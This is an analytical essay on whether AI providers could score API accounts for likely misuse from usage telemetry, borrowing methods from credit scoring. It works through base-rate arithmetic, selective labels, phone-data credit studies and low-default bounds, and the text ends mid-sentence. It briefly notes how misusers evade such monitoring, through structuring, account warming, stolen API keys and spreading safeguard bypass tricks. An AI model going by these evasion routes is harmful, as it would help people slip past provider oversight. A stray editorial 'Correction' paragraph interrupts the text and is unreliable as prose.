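# Scoring AI service accounts for likely misuse from usage records: what credit scoring can lend when confirmed cases are few

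## The question, the terms and the arithmetic of rare misuse

Credit scoring means predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan from records of how that borrower and earlier borrowers have behaved. The usual record is a credit history. When people have none, some lenders use other data, such as phone use, a practice called alternative-data credit scoring. Companies that sell access to AI models have a similar problem. They have many customers they have never met, some of whom will cheat them, break their terms or do serious harm, and they hold detailed records of how each customer uses the service. Could they predict misuse from those records as a lender predicts default?

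The customers in question hold API (application programming interface) accounts, which let their software send requests to a provider's AI model and pay for the answers. A customer may be a single programmer or a company whose app passes on questions from a hundred thousand people who have no dealings with the provider. OpenAI suggests that such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user, so that it can trace problems to that person. But OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes the codes as optional, and without them all of a company's users look like one customer, a problem that rarely arises with loans.

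### What a provider records

Usage telemetry is the record of how customers use an account, made up of times, volumes, payments, network addresses and tools, but not the text of the requests. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, made the same distinction for an earlier generation of AI services. They separated metadata, such as the start time, the customer's network address and the size of the input, from the images or audio that the customer sends and the results returned. They also noted that providers charge by the transaction and so must already collect much of the metadata.

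Today's providers collect more. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four count the input and output tokens (word fragments) for each request, with separate counts for the model's hidden reasoning and for text reused from a cache. All four can trace a request to an authenticated account, and most keep some record of the region that served it. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default but retains nothing for some customers by arrangement. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. These limits matter for prediction because if misuse comes to light after the logs are gone, the provider can no longer look up what the account was doing.

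Classifier flags fall between telemetry and text. Many providers run automatic classifiers over requests and store the resulting flags, such as "possible biological risk", in the account's record. A score that uses these flags doesn't use the text directly, but the flags are derived from it.

### From filters to customers

The simplest safeguard is a filter, in which a classifier examines a single request or answer and the provider blocks it if it looks dangerous. But some misuse can't be detected from a single request or answer. Javadi and colleagues give the example of face detection, where one call is unremarkable but a very high rate of calls from one customer may mean that somebody is watching a population. To tell the two apart, the provider has to look at the customer's record.

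Banks have judged customers this way for decades, through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what US law requires of banks. They must identify their customers, find out who really owns or controls a corporate customer, assess the risk each customer poses, look harder at the risky ones, keep monitoring, and report suspicious activity to the government. Under World Bank guidance published on Issuu, the bank draws up a risk profile when a customer signs up and uses it to decide how closely to watch the account.

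Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require the same of companies that rent out the computing power for training the largest AI models. Their monitoring would rely on chip-hours, which the companies already count for billing, and would not involve reading customers' code or data. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applied the idea to access to the models themselves. It suggested that developers vet people who want a model with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both good and harmful ends, much as banks ask for identity documents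 and sometimes review a customer's past transactions.

The move from chips to models greatly changes the scale. Egan and Heim set their threshold so high that it would have caught only a handful of models when they wrote, while an API provider handles a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by other software. Ansari thinks bank monitoring is still the closest analogue, and infers from it that KYC on individual transactions is feasible at scale. Banks do run such systems, which shows that a provider could run one too, but not how many of the customers it flagged would be guilty. Ansari also notes that AI companies today have authenticated identity and request tracing, "not full regulatory KYC".

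Some providers already judge customers to some extent, as well as filtering requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. If an organisation's requests keep reaching the high levels, OpenAI warns the organisation, and if they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off access to the model. According to OpenAI's help pages, many recent requests that look risky can trigger extra checks with some later models, and these apply to every request from the account, whatever its subject. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic asks some customers for identity documents when their activity looks fraudulent or abusive.

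OpenAI's system is essentially a tally with a threshold. A score in the lender's sense would be more ambitious because it would combine many signals, weight each one by how well it separated past misusers from everybody else, and rate an account before it had broken any rule.

### Treating misuse as default

To build a credit score, a lender starts with old loans and gives each a label, which is its known outcome, "repaid" or "defaulted". The lender uses a statistical model to find which features of the borrowers' records were associated with default, then applies the result to new applicants. For an AI provider, telemetry would replace the borrowers' records, and "confirmed misuse" would replace "defaulted".

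A lender learns of a default when the payment date passes and no money arrives, but a provider can label misuse only if somebody investigates. Statisticians speak of selective labels when outcomes are known only for cases that an earlier decision let through or singled out for investigation. Lenders have a version of this problem too, since they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have paid. The provider's version seems worse to me because accounts that nobody examined go into the data as innocent, and some of them are not.

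(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The provider's version is worse, because an account that nobody examined goes into the data as innocent, and some of those accounts are not.")

Anomaly detection is one option when labels are scarce, because it flags whatever is statistically unusual and needs no labels. Javadi and colleagues suggested it for finding misuse that nobody had foreseen. They assumed that most customers behave properly, so a customer who stands out is worth checking. They were clear that such patterns only hint at misuse; many honest customers are unusual too.

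### The arithmetic

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 1,000,000 API accounts and 100 of them belong to misusers. The base rate, meaning the share of all accounts that truly have the outcome (here, misuse), is 0.01%. Suppose also that the provider has a score that flags 90 of the 100, so its recall, the share of true cases it flags, is 90%. The score also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts.

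The score wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent accounts, which is 9,999. With the 90 misusers it catches, that makes 10,089 flagged accounts. The precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that are true cases, is about 0.9%. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would cut off about 111 innocent customers for each misuser it stopped.

Give the same score to a lender with 10,000 borrowers, 11% of whom default. It flags 990 of the 1,100 defaulters and 89 of the 8,900 others, for a precision of about 92%. Nothing about the score has changed. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and a share $f$ of innocent cases wrongly flagged,

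$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

and when $b$ is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first.

| Population | True cases | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 accounts, 0.01% misusers | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 accounts, 1% misusers | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 10,000 borrowers, 11% defaulters | 1,100 | 990 | 89 | 92% |

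AUC, the measure that credit researchers most often report, does not reflect this. It is the chance that a score ranks a random true case above a random other case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the score in the example has only two values, flagged and unflagged, and ties count as half, its AUC is 0.945 in every row of the table. So a high AUC on a loan book is little help in estimating how many innocent customers a score of the same quality would flag among API accounts.

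For half of its flags to be right at the same recall, the score could flag only 90 innocent accounts, or about one in 11,000. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* puts false positive rates in anomaly detection at "often 20-40%". It doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of, but if it means the share of ordinary accounts flagged, even the low end would produce about 200,000 false flags in the example.

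Still, a precision of 0.9% has some value. An investigator who picked accounts at random would have to open about 10,000 files to find one misuser, but would need to open only about 112 with the score. At half an hour a file, reviewing every flagged account would take about 5,000 hours, which a large company could pay for if the harm were grave enough. The score might be worth using to decide which accounts to look at more closely, but it would be a terrible reason to ban people.

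### Three things called misuse

The example treats misuse as one thing with one base rate, and it isn't.

Fraud against the provider is the kind of misuse most like a bad loan. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* (2026) describes a service called Poison Claude, which sells cut-price access to Anthropic's models for cryptocurrency and attributes its prices to "bonus credits" from bought accounts. Amazon was offering $100 in cloud credits at the time, with another $100 for completing certain activities, and Okta thinks fraudulent registrations probably supplied the access. Such fraud should leave traces in sign-up, payment and network records. It also costs the provider money, so unpaid bills and reversed payments provide labels with little investigation.

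The person misusing an account may not be its owner. Unit 42, the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, reports a growing number of cases in which criminals obtain legitimate developers' API keys and run up charges on their accounts. A sudden jump in usage might well reveal the theft, but labeling the account holder a misuser would blame the victim.

High-volume breaches of the provider's terms include access from a country the provider does not serve and illicit distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another where the terms forbid it. The volume itself shows up in usage records, and labels are abundant. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year (January 2026 edition) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition).

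I would be cautious about treating these bans as a training set.

The ban totals cover both consumer and API accounts, and combine breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. A sixteenfold rise in a year could reflect more abuse, better detection or more throwaway accounts, and the totals don't distinguish between these causes. Some of the labels are also wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans.

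The number of labels also depends on how easy the misuse is to detect. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images, and only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar conduct. These counts don't measure how common each kind of misuse is, because matching fingerprints is easy and nearly certain, while recognising grooming takes judgement.

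The figure of 100 in a million is meant to illustrate rare, grave harm, such as help with building a weapon, though nobody knows the true number. Confirmed cases are few, and they may leave little trace in telemetry. A poisoner and a chemistry student could each send a few dozen requests over a week and leave the same billing record. Harmful and legitimate use are hard to tell apart even from the text of the requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company's safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research. If a provider trained one score on all its bans together, the score would detect fraud and bulk abuse, because the grave cases would be a tiny share of the data.

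### Three questions for the analogy

Can a provider learn a usable score from so few confirmed cases? Even measuring how well a score works is difficult. If a score catches nine of ten known misusers, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. That interval also assumes the ten are typical of the misusers nobody has found.

The score may stop working once misusers adapt to it. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began to split their money across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expect buyers of computing power to do the same. A change over time in the behaviour that a score relies on is called drift, and here the people the provider most wants to catch have the strongest reason to cause it.

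May a provider also score people who have not agreed to it? Javadi and colleagues point out that a network address is likely to count as personal data under EU law, and that a provider may be unable to tell whose consent it needs without first processing the data. The customer who opened the account has at least accepted some terms, but the thousands of people using it may never have heard of the provider.

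## Scoring borrowers from their phone records

A phone company in a middle-income South American country wanted to move some customers from prepaid plans to postpaid plans, which are billed at the end of the month. A postpaid plan is a small loan, here about $30 a month, so the company needed to know who would pay. Credit bureaus, which keep records of people's borrowing, were of limited help because only 34% of adults in the country had a bank account. However, 89% of households had a mobile phone. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2019) tested whether the company's own phone records could predict who would pay.

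Björkegren and Grissen studied 7,068 subscribers who had accepted the company's offer to switch. A subscriber counted as defaulting if a bill went more than 15 days overdue, at which point the company cancelled the service and reported the subscriber to the credit bureau. About 11%, or roughly 780 people, defaulted. The researchers then checked whether the calls and texts each person had made before switching, about 16 weeks' worth for the typical subscriber, could have predicted who would default.

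These records resemble an AI provider's usage telemetry. They show the time and length of each call, a code for the other party and the location of the phone tower, but not what anyone said or wrote. They also leave out balances, top-ups and charges, which would probably have helped.

### From call records to indicators

A statistical model can't easily use a raw list of calls, since one person has 200 of them and another has 3,000. Björkegren and Grissen turned the lists into comparable numbers in three steps. They first wrote down each call, text or movement between towers as an event, with characteristics such as the hour, the day of the week and whether it fell in a discount period. Then they counted, for each person, how many events had each value of each characteristic:

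$$D_{iek} = \left[\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{X_{ietk} = d\}\right]_{d}$$

Here $i$ is the person, $e$ the type of event, $k$ the characteristic, $t$ the time of the event and $d$ each value the characteristic can take. The term in the sum is 1 if the event has that value and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts the events with each value. If $e$ is "call" and $k$ is "hour of the day", the result is 24 counts, one for each hour.

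The last step summarizes each tally by its average, variation, trend over time and periodicity, meaning how strongly it repeats weekly or monthly. It also computes statistics for pairs of tallies, such as whether a person's texts and calls rise and fall together. This gives about 5,500 indicators, about 4,000 of which measure variation.

Many of these indicators have a plausible link to repayment. Somebody whose use is steady may manage money carefully. A monthly cycle suggests a salary, and a person whose calls get returned may have friends or business contacts to fall back on. But no single indicator predicted much. The strongest, a measure of rhythm in daily texting, had a correlation of about 0.16 with repayment, compared with 0.07 for the credit bureau's summary score.

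Björkegren and Grissen wanted indicators with an intuitive link to default because they had about seven times as many indicators as defaulters. With so few defaulters, some indicators will correlate with default by chance. Unlimited data would reveal which ones, but with limited data it helps to start from indicators that have some reason to predict default. Björkegren and Grissen add that lenders distrust black boxes. They also left out the identity of a person's contacts because they were reluctant to let somebody's access to credit depend on their friends.

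An AI provider could run the same three steps on API requests, using tokens, tools and network addresses in place of calls and towers, and it would soon have thousands of indicators too. The intuition is harder to supply, because although it's easy to guess that a fraudster with free credits will sign up, use them all and leave, it's much less clear what daily pattern of use goes with planning a poisoning.

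### Comparing people within the same week

Timing can also produce false predictors. Suppose the company switched one batch of subscribers just after a holiday, and this batch happened to default more than usual. Everyone in the batch would have the same burst of holiday calls at the same point in their records. A model could then treat bursts of calls as a sign of default, when they only reflect the date of the switch.

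To prevent this, Björkegren and Grissen built models that compare people only with others who switched in the same week. One is a linear regression with a separate constant for each week. The constant accounts for that week's default rate, so the indicators are fitted only to differences in repayment among people who switched that week. Future weeks have no constant yet, so predictions use an average of the past constants, weighted by how many people switched each week. The other model trains a separate random forest (an average of many decision trees) on each week and combines the forests with the same weighting.

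Each model went through two tests. The first held back a random fifth of subscribers at a time, from the same period as the training data. The second used subscribers who switched early for training and those who switched late for testing.

| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau data, random forest | 0.516 | 0.507 |
| Credit bureau data, logistic regression | 0.565 | 0.550 |
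| Phone records, random forest | 0.710 | 0.631 |
| Phone records, logistic regression | 0.760 | 0.595 |
| Phone records within weeks, random forests | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| Phone records within weeks, linear regression | 0.633 | 0.593 |

Among subscribers who had a credit bureau file, the phone models reached AUCs of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for the bureau models. The phone models did about as well for people without a file, whom the bureau couldn't score.

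The model that looked best, at 0.760, fell to 0.595 when tested on the later period. The within-week models held up better but ended close to the standard ones, with 0.641 against 0.631 for the forests and 0.593 against 0.595 for the regressions. Comparing people within weeks barely improved predictions for the later period, but it gave a more realistic estimate in advance, so that a company wouldn't expect 0.76 and get 0.60. Björkegren and Grissen treat the later test as a rough check because it covers a single period and uses only half of the phone data.

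In their more cautious models, the within-week forests, the fifth of subscribers ranked riskiest defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth ranked safest. Among people with bureau files, if the company had accepted only the half ranked safer, 9.7% of those accepted would have defaulted if it had ranked them by the bureau's data, and 8.3% if it had used the phone records. The gain was modest, but the company later adopted a similar scoring system.

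A phone account, like an API account, can have more than one user. When a family shares a phone, the score describes the account rather than any one person. Björkegren and Grissen argue that this does no harm as long as people share phones in the same way when the model is trained and when it is in use. That argument is much weaker for an API account with a hundred thousand users, because a single misuser would hardly change the account's averages.

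### Lending in order to learn

The study could compare scoring rules fairly because the phone company, which wanted to learn about the risks, made offers to people with good bureau records, terrible ones and none. About 41% of the subscribers in the study had close to the worst possible bureau score. The sample still wasn't random, because the company favoured heavier phone users and people had to accept the offer.

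Most lenders have only selective labels, since they refuse the people who look risky and so don't learn whether those people would have repaid. The problem also arises outside credit. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant is released.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured the damage from selective labels using real loans that a lender had approved at random, data that few researchers ever get. Selective labels distort both the training and the testing of a score. A score tested only on accepted customers looks better than it is, because the hard cases are missing. One common remedy is to guess how the rejected applicants would have behaved and add the guesses to the training data, but even the improved version in the paper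 helped only modestly. Correcting the test helped more, and Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender who used their corrected measure to decide how many applicants to accept would make about 8% more profit.

A lender can also collect the missing labels by lending to some applicants who score below its usual cut-off. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) describes how to do this while limiting losses. The lender sets a floor somewhat below the cut-off and occasionally accepts applicants who score between the two. It controls how often it does this and how low the floor goes. It can also offer a micro-loan instead of the full amount, which puts less money at risk but gives less reliable evidence, because somebody may repay a tiny loan and still default on a large one.

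It then takes time to learn which cases were bad. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Ant International, a payments company that predicts which card payments will turn out to be fraudulent. Of the fraud reports the company had received on payments from April and May 2026, about 66% came within 30 days and 94% within 90.

For payment fraud, an AI provider could get labels in the same way. In June and July 2026, Ant ran its new score on some merchants' payments for eight weeks without letting it block anything, because a blocked payment can never produce a chargeback (a payment that the bank reverses after a complaint). A provider could score new accounts for two months without acting on the scores, then see which ones had paid with stolen cards.

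For other kinds of misuse, labels come only from investigation, so waiting isn't enough. The provider would have to investigate randomly chosen accounts. At half an hour per account, finding 100 misusers would take about 5,000 hours if 1% of accounts were misusing the service, and about 500,000 hours if one in 10,000 were.

The provider could cut this cost by sampling high-scoring accounts more heavily, as long as every account keeps some chance of review. To estimate the overall rate of misuse, it then weights each reviewed account by the inverse of that chance, so a low-scoring account with a one-in-1,000 chance of review stands for 1,000 accounts. The estimates will be unstable, because finding a single misuser among those low-scoring accounts would add 1,000 to the estimated number of misusers.

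The bigger difference is in how much harm a bad outcome does. The phone company risked about $30 a month on each subscriber. No provider would let an account it suspected of weapons work run for eight weeks to learn the outcome. For grave cases, a provider could ask its own staff to play the misuser on test accounts and use the resulting records as labeled examples of misuse. This is safe and would at least show whether the score can detect anything. But the examples would reflect how staff imagine misuse, and real misusers may behave differently.

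The closest thing to a micro-loan is restricted access, with low limits or a weaker model. It has the same flaw as a micro-loan, probably in a worse form, since someone planning serious misuse has a strong reason to behave well until the limits are lifted. Han and colleagues describe a similar tactic, which they call account warming, in which fraudsters build up weeks of ordinary-looking activity on a payment account before using it for fraud.

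### How many labels are enough?

Two other credit studies help distinguish a low default rate from a low number of defaults. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that shipped goods before collecting payment. Only about 1% of customers defaulted, but that still comes to some 2,700 defaults.

The predictors were ten facts available to any website, such as the type of device, the email provider and the time of day. The default rate was 5.1% among customers who mistyped their email address and about 2% among those who bought between midnight and six in the morning. Together, the ten facts gave an AUC of 0.696, slightly better than the credit bureau score's 0.683, and combining the two gave 0.736. The shop had already turned away customers whose predicted default rate exceeded 10%, so these labels also cover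 only accepted customers.

An AI provider sees much of the same information when a customer signs up, but much of its value to the furniture shop seems to come from its link to income. iPhone owners tend to be richer than Android owners, and richer people are more likely to pay their bills. Being richer doesn't obviously make someone less likely to misuse an AI model. Numbers in email addresses are a more promising clue. Fraud accounted for 10 to 15% of the defaults, and the customers who committed it more often had numbers in their email addresses, perhaps because they were creating addresses in bulk.

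Ots, Liiv and Tur (2020), in *Mobile Phone Usage Data for Credit Scoring*, studied just 2,503 customers of a European lender, but 39% of them had fallen 90 days behind, so the sample contained nearly 1,000 defaulters. They report a best AUC of 0.62 using 22 indicators from the customers' phones.

That figure is the highest of 45 results, from five methods, three ways of preparing the data and three sizes of test set. It comes from a test on about 250 people, where chance alone can shift an AUC by 0.07 in either direction. When the test set was a quarter of the customers instead of a tenth, the same method scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. The study had nearly 1,000 labelled defaulters, far more than any provider is likely to have for the most serious misuse.

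### Learning from unlabelled histories

More recent work tries to get around the shortage of labels by learning mostly from unlabelled records. The idea comes from language models, which learn from huge amounts of text before they are trained for a particular task. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRAGMA*, using 24 billion events from 26 million users of the online bank Revolut. They hid parts of each user's record and trained a model to fill in the gaps, which requires no knowledge of who defaulted. They then adjusted a small part of the model for each task using labelled cases. For fraud, the resulting model found 17% more of the true cases than the same kind of model trained from scratch on the labels alone, and its precision was 8% higher. Both gains are relative, and Revolut has not disclosed the absolute figures.

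Ant's researchers do publish theirs. They pretrained a model on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories. They cut each history in two and trained the model to use the earlier part to pick out a statistical summary of the later part from a set of decoys. If the decoys for a customer with three payments come from customers with 300, the model can find the right match by volume alone. So they chose decoys with similar activity, which made the model learn subtler habits, such as switching cards after a bank declines a payment. In one test, the finished score caught 24.6% of fraud with matched decoys, compared with 5.6% with random ones.

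The most relevant result comes from a digital wallet business, where the pretrained model was tuned on only 76 confirmed cases. It caught 27.8% of the fraud on average when limited to flagging 0.5% of payments. Without pretraining, the same model caught 3.3% with the 76 cases and 10.4% with all 732 cases in the training set.

This is the best evidence in the credit and payments literature that a few dozen labels could be enough. However, the researchers used a separate validation set with another 807 confirmed cases to choose the model's settings and decide when to stop training. A provider with only 76 cases in total couldn't have done this. They didn't report results for the next sizes down, 34 and 7 cases. Even at 76, average precision, which summarises how many flags are right across the whole ranking, was only 0.82% and varied widely between runs.

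Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe a larger model that uses links between accounts as well as payment histories. They report that in a four-month live test it cut losses by 38% compared with Ant's older system. The TRIDENT-Seq paper attributes the same test result, with the same dates and figures, to the smaller model. The two reports should therefore count as one result, and it's unclear how much of the gain came from the links. Such links could matter to an AI provider whose misusers each open many accounts.

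Pretraining makes less difference when there are many labelled loans. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares general-purpose models, pretrained on other tables of data, with ordinary credit-scoring methods. With 750 loans, the best pretrained model had an AUC of 0.700, against 0.673 for logistic regression. With 30,000 loans, it beat the best conventional method by less than 0.01.

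An AI provider has the enormous number of unlabelled histories that these methods need most. The value of pretraining would depend on whether misuse leaves a pattern in them, as card fraud does. In one cluster of suspicious-looking histories at Ant, the typical gap between a failed payment and the next attempt was under five minutes, compared with almost a day elsewhere.

### The same ranking at one in 10,000

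Suppose an AI provider had a score about as good as the phone score, and that one account in 10,000 belonged to a misuser. Suppose also that the fifth of accounts scored as riskiest had twice the average rate of misuse. This is generous, because a 2.8-fold gap between the top and bottom fifths, with the rates rising in even steps between them, would put the top fifth at only about 1.5 times the average.

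If one in 10,000 accounts belongs to a misuser, twice that rate among flagged accounts is one in 5,000. Out of a million accounts, the provider would flag 200,000 and find 40 misusers among them. The other 60 would be in the group it had marked as safer.

A score as good as Ant's would do far better. If the flagged 0.5% of accounts contained 27.8% of the misusers, those accounts would be about 55 times as risky as average, with roughly one misuser in every 180. A team of investigators could reasonably read the 5,000 files, and would find about 28 misusers and miss the other 72.

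Even the weaker score can raise a lender's profit. Take 10,000 borrowers with $30 loans and the phone study's 11% default rate, and assume that the lender earns $5 on each repaid loan and loses the full $30 on each default. If it lends to everybody, it makes $11,500. With the same even steps as before, about 16% of the riskiest fifth will default. If the lender refuses all 2,000 of them, it avoids 324 defaults but turns away 1,676 people who would have repaid, about five out of every six it refuses. Its profit still rises by about 12%, to $12,840.

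The lender does not need to know which of the 2,000 would have defaulted. Each mistake costs it a small, known amount, and the mistakes average out over thousands of loans. This is why lenders work hard for small improvements. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports a 1.25% gain in AUC on credit default from a model pretrained on transactions, which it describes as three times the gain from a typical new model that makes a significant difference to the business.

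An AI provider can reason like this about customers who take free credits and never pay. It might lose $200 on each one, so it can set the free allowance at a level where revenue from honest customers covers the losses. It can't do this for help with a weapon, because one missed case could do more harm than the revenue from all the other accounts could offset, and such cases are too few to average over. Mistaken refusals also harm particular customers. Being refused a $30 phone plan is a nuisance, but a company that has built its product on an AI model could lose its business if the provider suspends its account by mistake.

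## Loan books with almost no defaults

Some lenders also have very few defaults to learn from. A bank that lends to governments, other banks or very large companies can go years without one. It still needs to estimate each borrower's probability of default, because international banking rules use that figure to set how much capital the bank must hold against losses, and an estimate of zero would be far too optimistic.

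*Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposed a way to make a cautious estimate of the probability of default from a record with no defaults. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) describes the method as widely used.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that each of $n$ borrowers defaults with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that nobody defaults is $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the harder it becomes to explain a clean record as luck. Pluto and Tasche raise $p$ until that chance has fallen to $1-g$, where $g$ is the chosen confidence level, and take the result as the upper bound:

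$$p_{\max} = 1 - (1-g)^{1/n}$$

If none of a bank's 1,000 borrowers default in a year, the 95% upper confidence bound on the annual default rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/1000}$, or about 0.3%. At that rate, the bank would have a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no defaults in a year. For $n$ borrowers, the 95% bound is approximately $3/n$.

An AI provider could use the same formula, but $n$ would have to be the number of accounts it had investigated. If it investigated 1,000 randomly chosen accounts and found no misuse, there could still be about 3,000 misusers among a million accounts. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, it would have to investigate about 30,000 accounts and find no misuse, which would take 15,000 hours at half an hour each. These figures assume that investigators recognise misuse whenever they see it, and the bound doubles if they miss half of it.

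Banks usually sort borrowers into grades, and Pluto and Tasche extend the bound to each grade with their "most prudent estimation" principle. Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A (the safest), 400 in B and 300 in C. They assume only that A is no riskier than B, and B no riskier than C. In the worst case for A, all three grades are equally risky, so they calculate A's bound from all 800 borrowers. They calculate B's bound from the 700 borrowers in B and C, and C's from its own 300.

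| Grade | Borrowers pooled | No defaults, independent | No defaults, correlated | Three defaults, independent | Three defaults, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.97% | 3.42% |
| B | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% | 1.10% | 3.77% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% | 1.57% | 4.41% |

All these bounds are at 95% confidence. In the columns with three defaults, two were in grade B and one in C. Grade A's bound still rises, because its pool includes the other grades. Even assuming independent defaults, every grade's bound in the three-default case is well above the portfolio's actual default rate of 0.375%. Pluto and Tasche acknowledge that practitioners may find this too cautious. They suggest scaling the figures down and favour confidence levels below 95%. For grade A with no defaults, the bound assuming independence rises from 0.09% at 50% confidence to 0.86% at 99.9%.

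The correlated columns deal with a more serious problem. Borrowers tend to default together, since a recession hurts them all, so 800 clean records from one good year are not 800 separate pieces of evidence. Pluto and Tasche model the change in the value of borrower $i$'s assets as

$$V_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_i$$

where $S$ is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and $\xi_i$ is the borrower's own luck. A borrower defaults if $V_i$ falls below a threshold. They set $\rho$ at 12%, the lowest value in the banking rules' formula for companies, and that alone makes A's bound about three and a half times as high when there are no defaults. Several years of data help, because each year brings a new $S$. After five clean years, A's bound drops to 0.16%.

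Misuse can be correlated too. One person may run hundreds of accounts, or a trick for getting around a model's safeguards may spread online in a week. A quarter with little misuse would then be weak evidence about the next one, and a provider that replaces its models every few months doesn't have five comparable years of data to pool.

### A ranking taken on trust

The method bounds how many borrowers will default but doesn't identify which ones. Pluto and Tasche state that they assume the ranking is correct. With no defaults, A's bound is lower than C's only because its pool has 800 borrowers and C's has 300. If a bank shuffled its borrowers at random among the grades and kept each grade the same size, it would get the same bounds.

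Lenders to governments and large firms can rank borrowers without relying on default records, for example by having analysts study each borrower's finances. An AI provider has no equivalent expertise about which usage records are associated with weapons work. It could use this method to report that serious misuse is probably below some rate, which would be useful, but it would still need a score to decide which accounts to review.

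### Testing a score on a handful of cases

If the provider did have a score, it would need confirmed cases to test it, and these are few. Banks have the same problem with loans to large borrowers. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, notes that a typical portfolio of such loans has at most 1,000 borrowers, so there may well be fewer than 20 defaults in a year.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out how far chance can move a measured AUC. They were writing about radiologists who rate scans, but the formula applies to any score. With $m$ misusers, $k$ innocent accounts and an AUC of $A$, the standard error is

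$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (k-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mk}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random misusers both score higher than a random innocent account, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random misuser scores higher than two random innocent accounts. Hanley and McNeil approximate $Q_1$ as $A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2$ as $2A^2/(1+A)$.

If the measured AUC is 0.75, then $A^2$ is 0.5625, $Q_1$ is 0.6 and $Q_2$ is about 0.643. When innocent accounts far outnumber misusers, only the last term in the numerator matters, and the standard error is close to $\sqrt{0.0804/m}$. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

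| Confirmed cases | Standard error | 95% margin | Range for the true AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.127 | 0.248 | 0.502 to 0.998 |
| 28 | 0.054 | 0.105 | 0.645 to 0.855 |
| 777 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.730 to 0.770 |

The largest case count is about the number of defaulters in the South American phone study, and 28 is the number of cases available for building one security product's abuse score. With five cases, the range extends from no better than guessing to nearly perfect. Increasing the number of innocent accounts from 1,000 to a million only reduces the five-case margin from 0.249 to 0.248. Halving the margin requires four times as many misusers.

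The range in the five-case row is itself unreliable. Hanley and McNeil warn that symmetric ranges like this one break down in small samples. They suggest working out how many independent comparisons between one misuser and one innocent account would give the same standard error, then using an exact interval for that number. Five cases are equivalent to about 12 such comparisons. If the score gets nine of the 12 right, the exact interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.95, so a score that measured 0.75 could rank accounts worse than chance.

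Choosing between two scores takes even more data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that each score needs 565 positive and 565 negative cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75. Testing both scores on the same accounts would reduce the number, but almost certainly not to as few as five.

### Regression for rare events

Some statistical methods are designed for data with few positive cases. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, developed theirs for political scientists who study war. Of their 303,814 records, each covering one pair of countries in one year, only 1,042 were for pairs at war.

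Logistic regression gives each case a probability by adding up its weighted features and a constant, then squeezing the sum into the range from 0 to 1. King and Zeng's first recommendation is to keep all the positive cases and only a random sample of the rest, since the hundred-thousandth peaceful pair adds almost nothing. This makes positives far too common in the sample, but the distortion affects only the constant, and the researcher can remove it by subtracting

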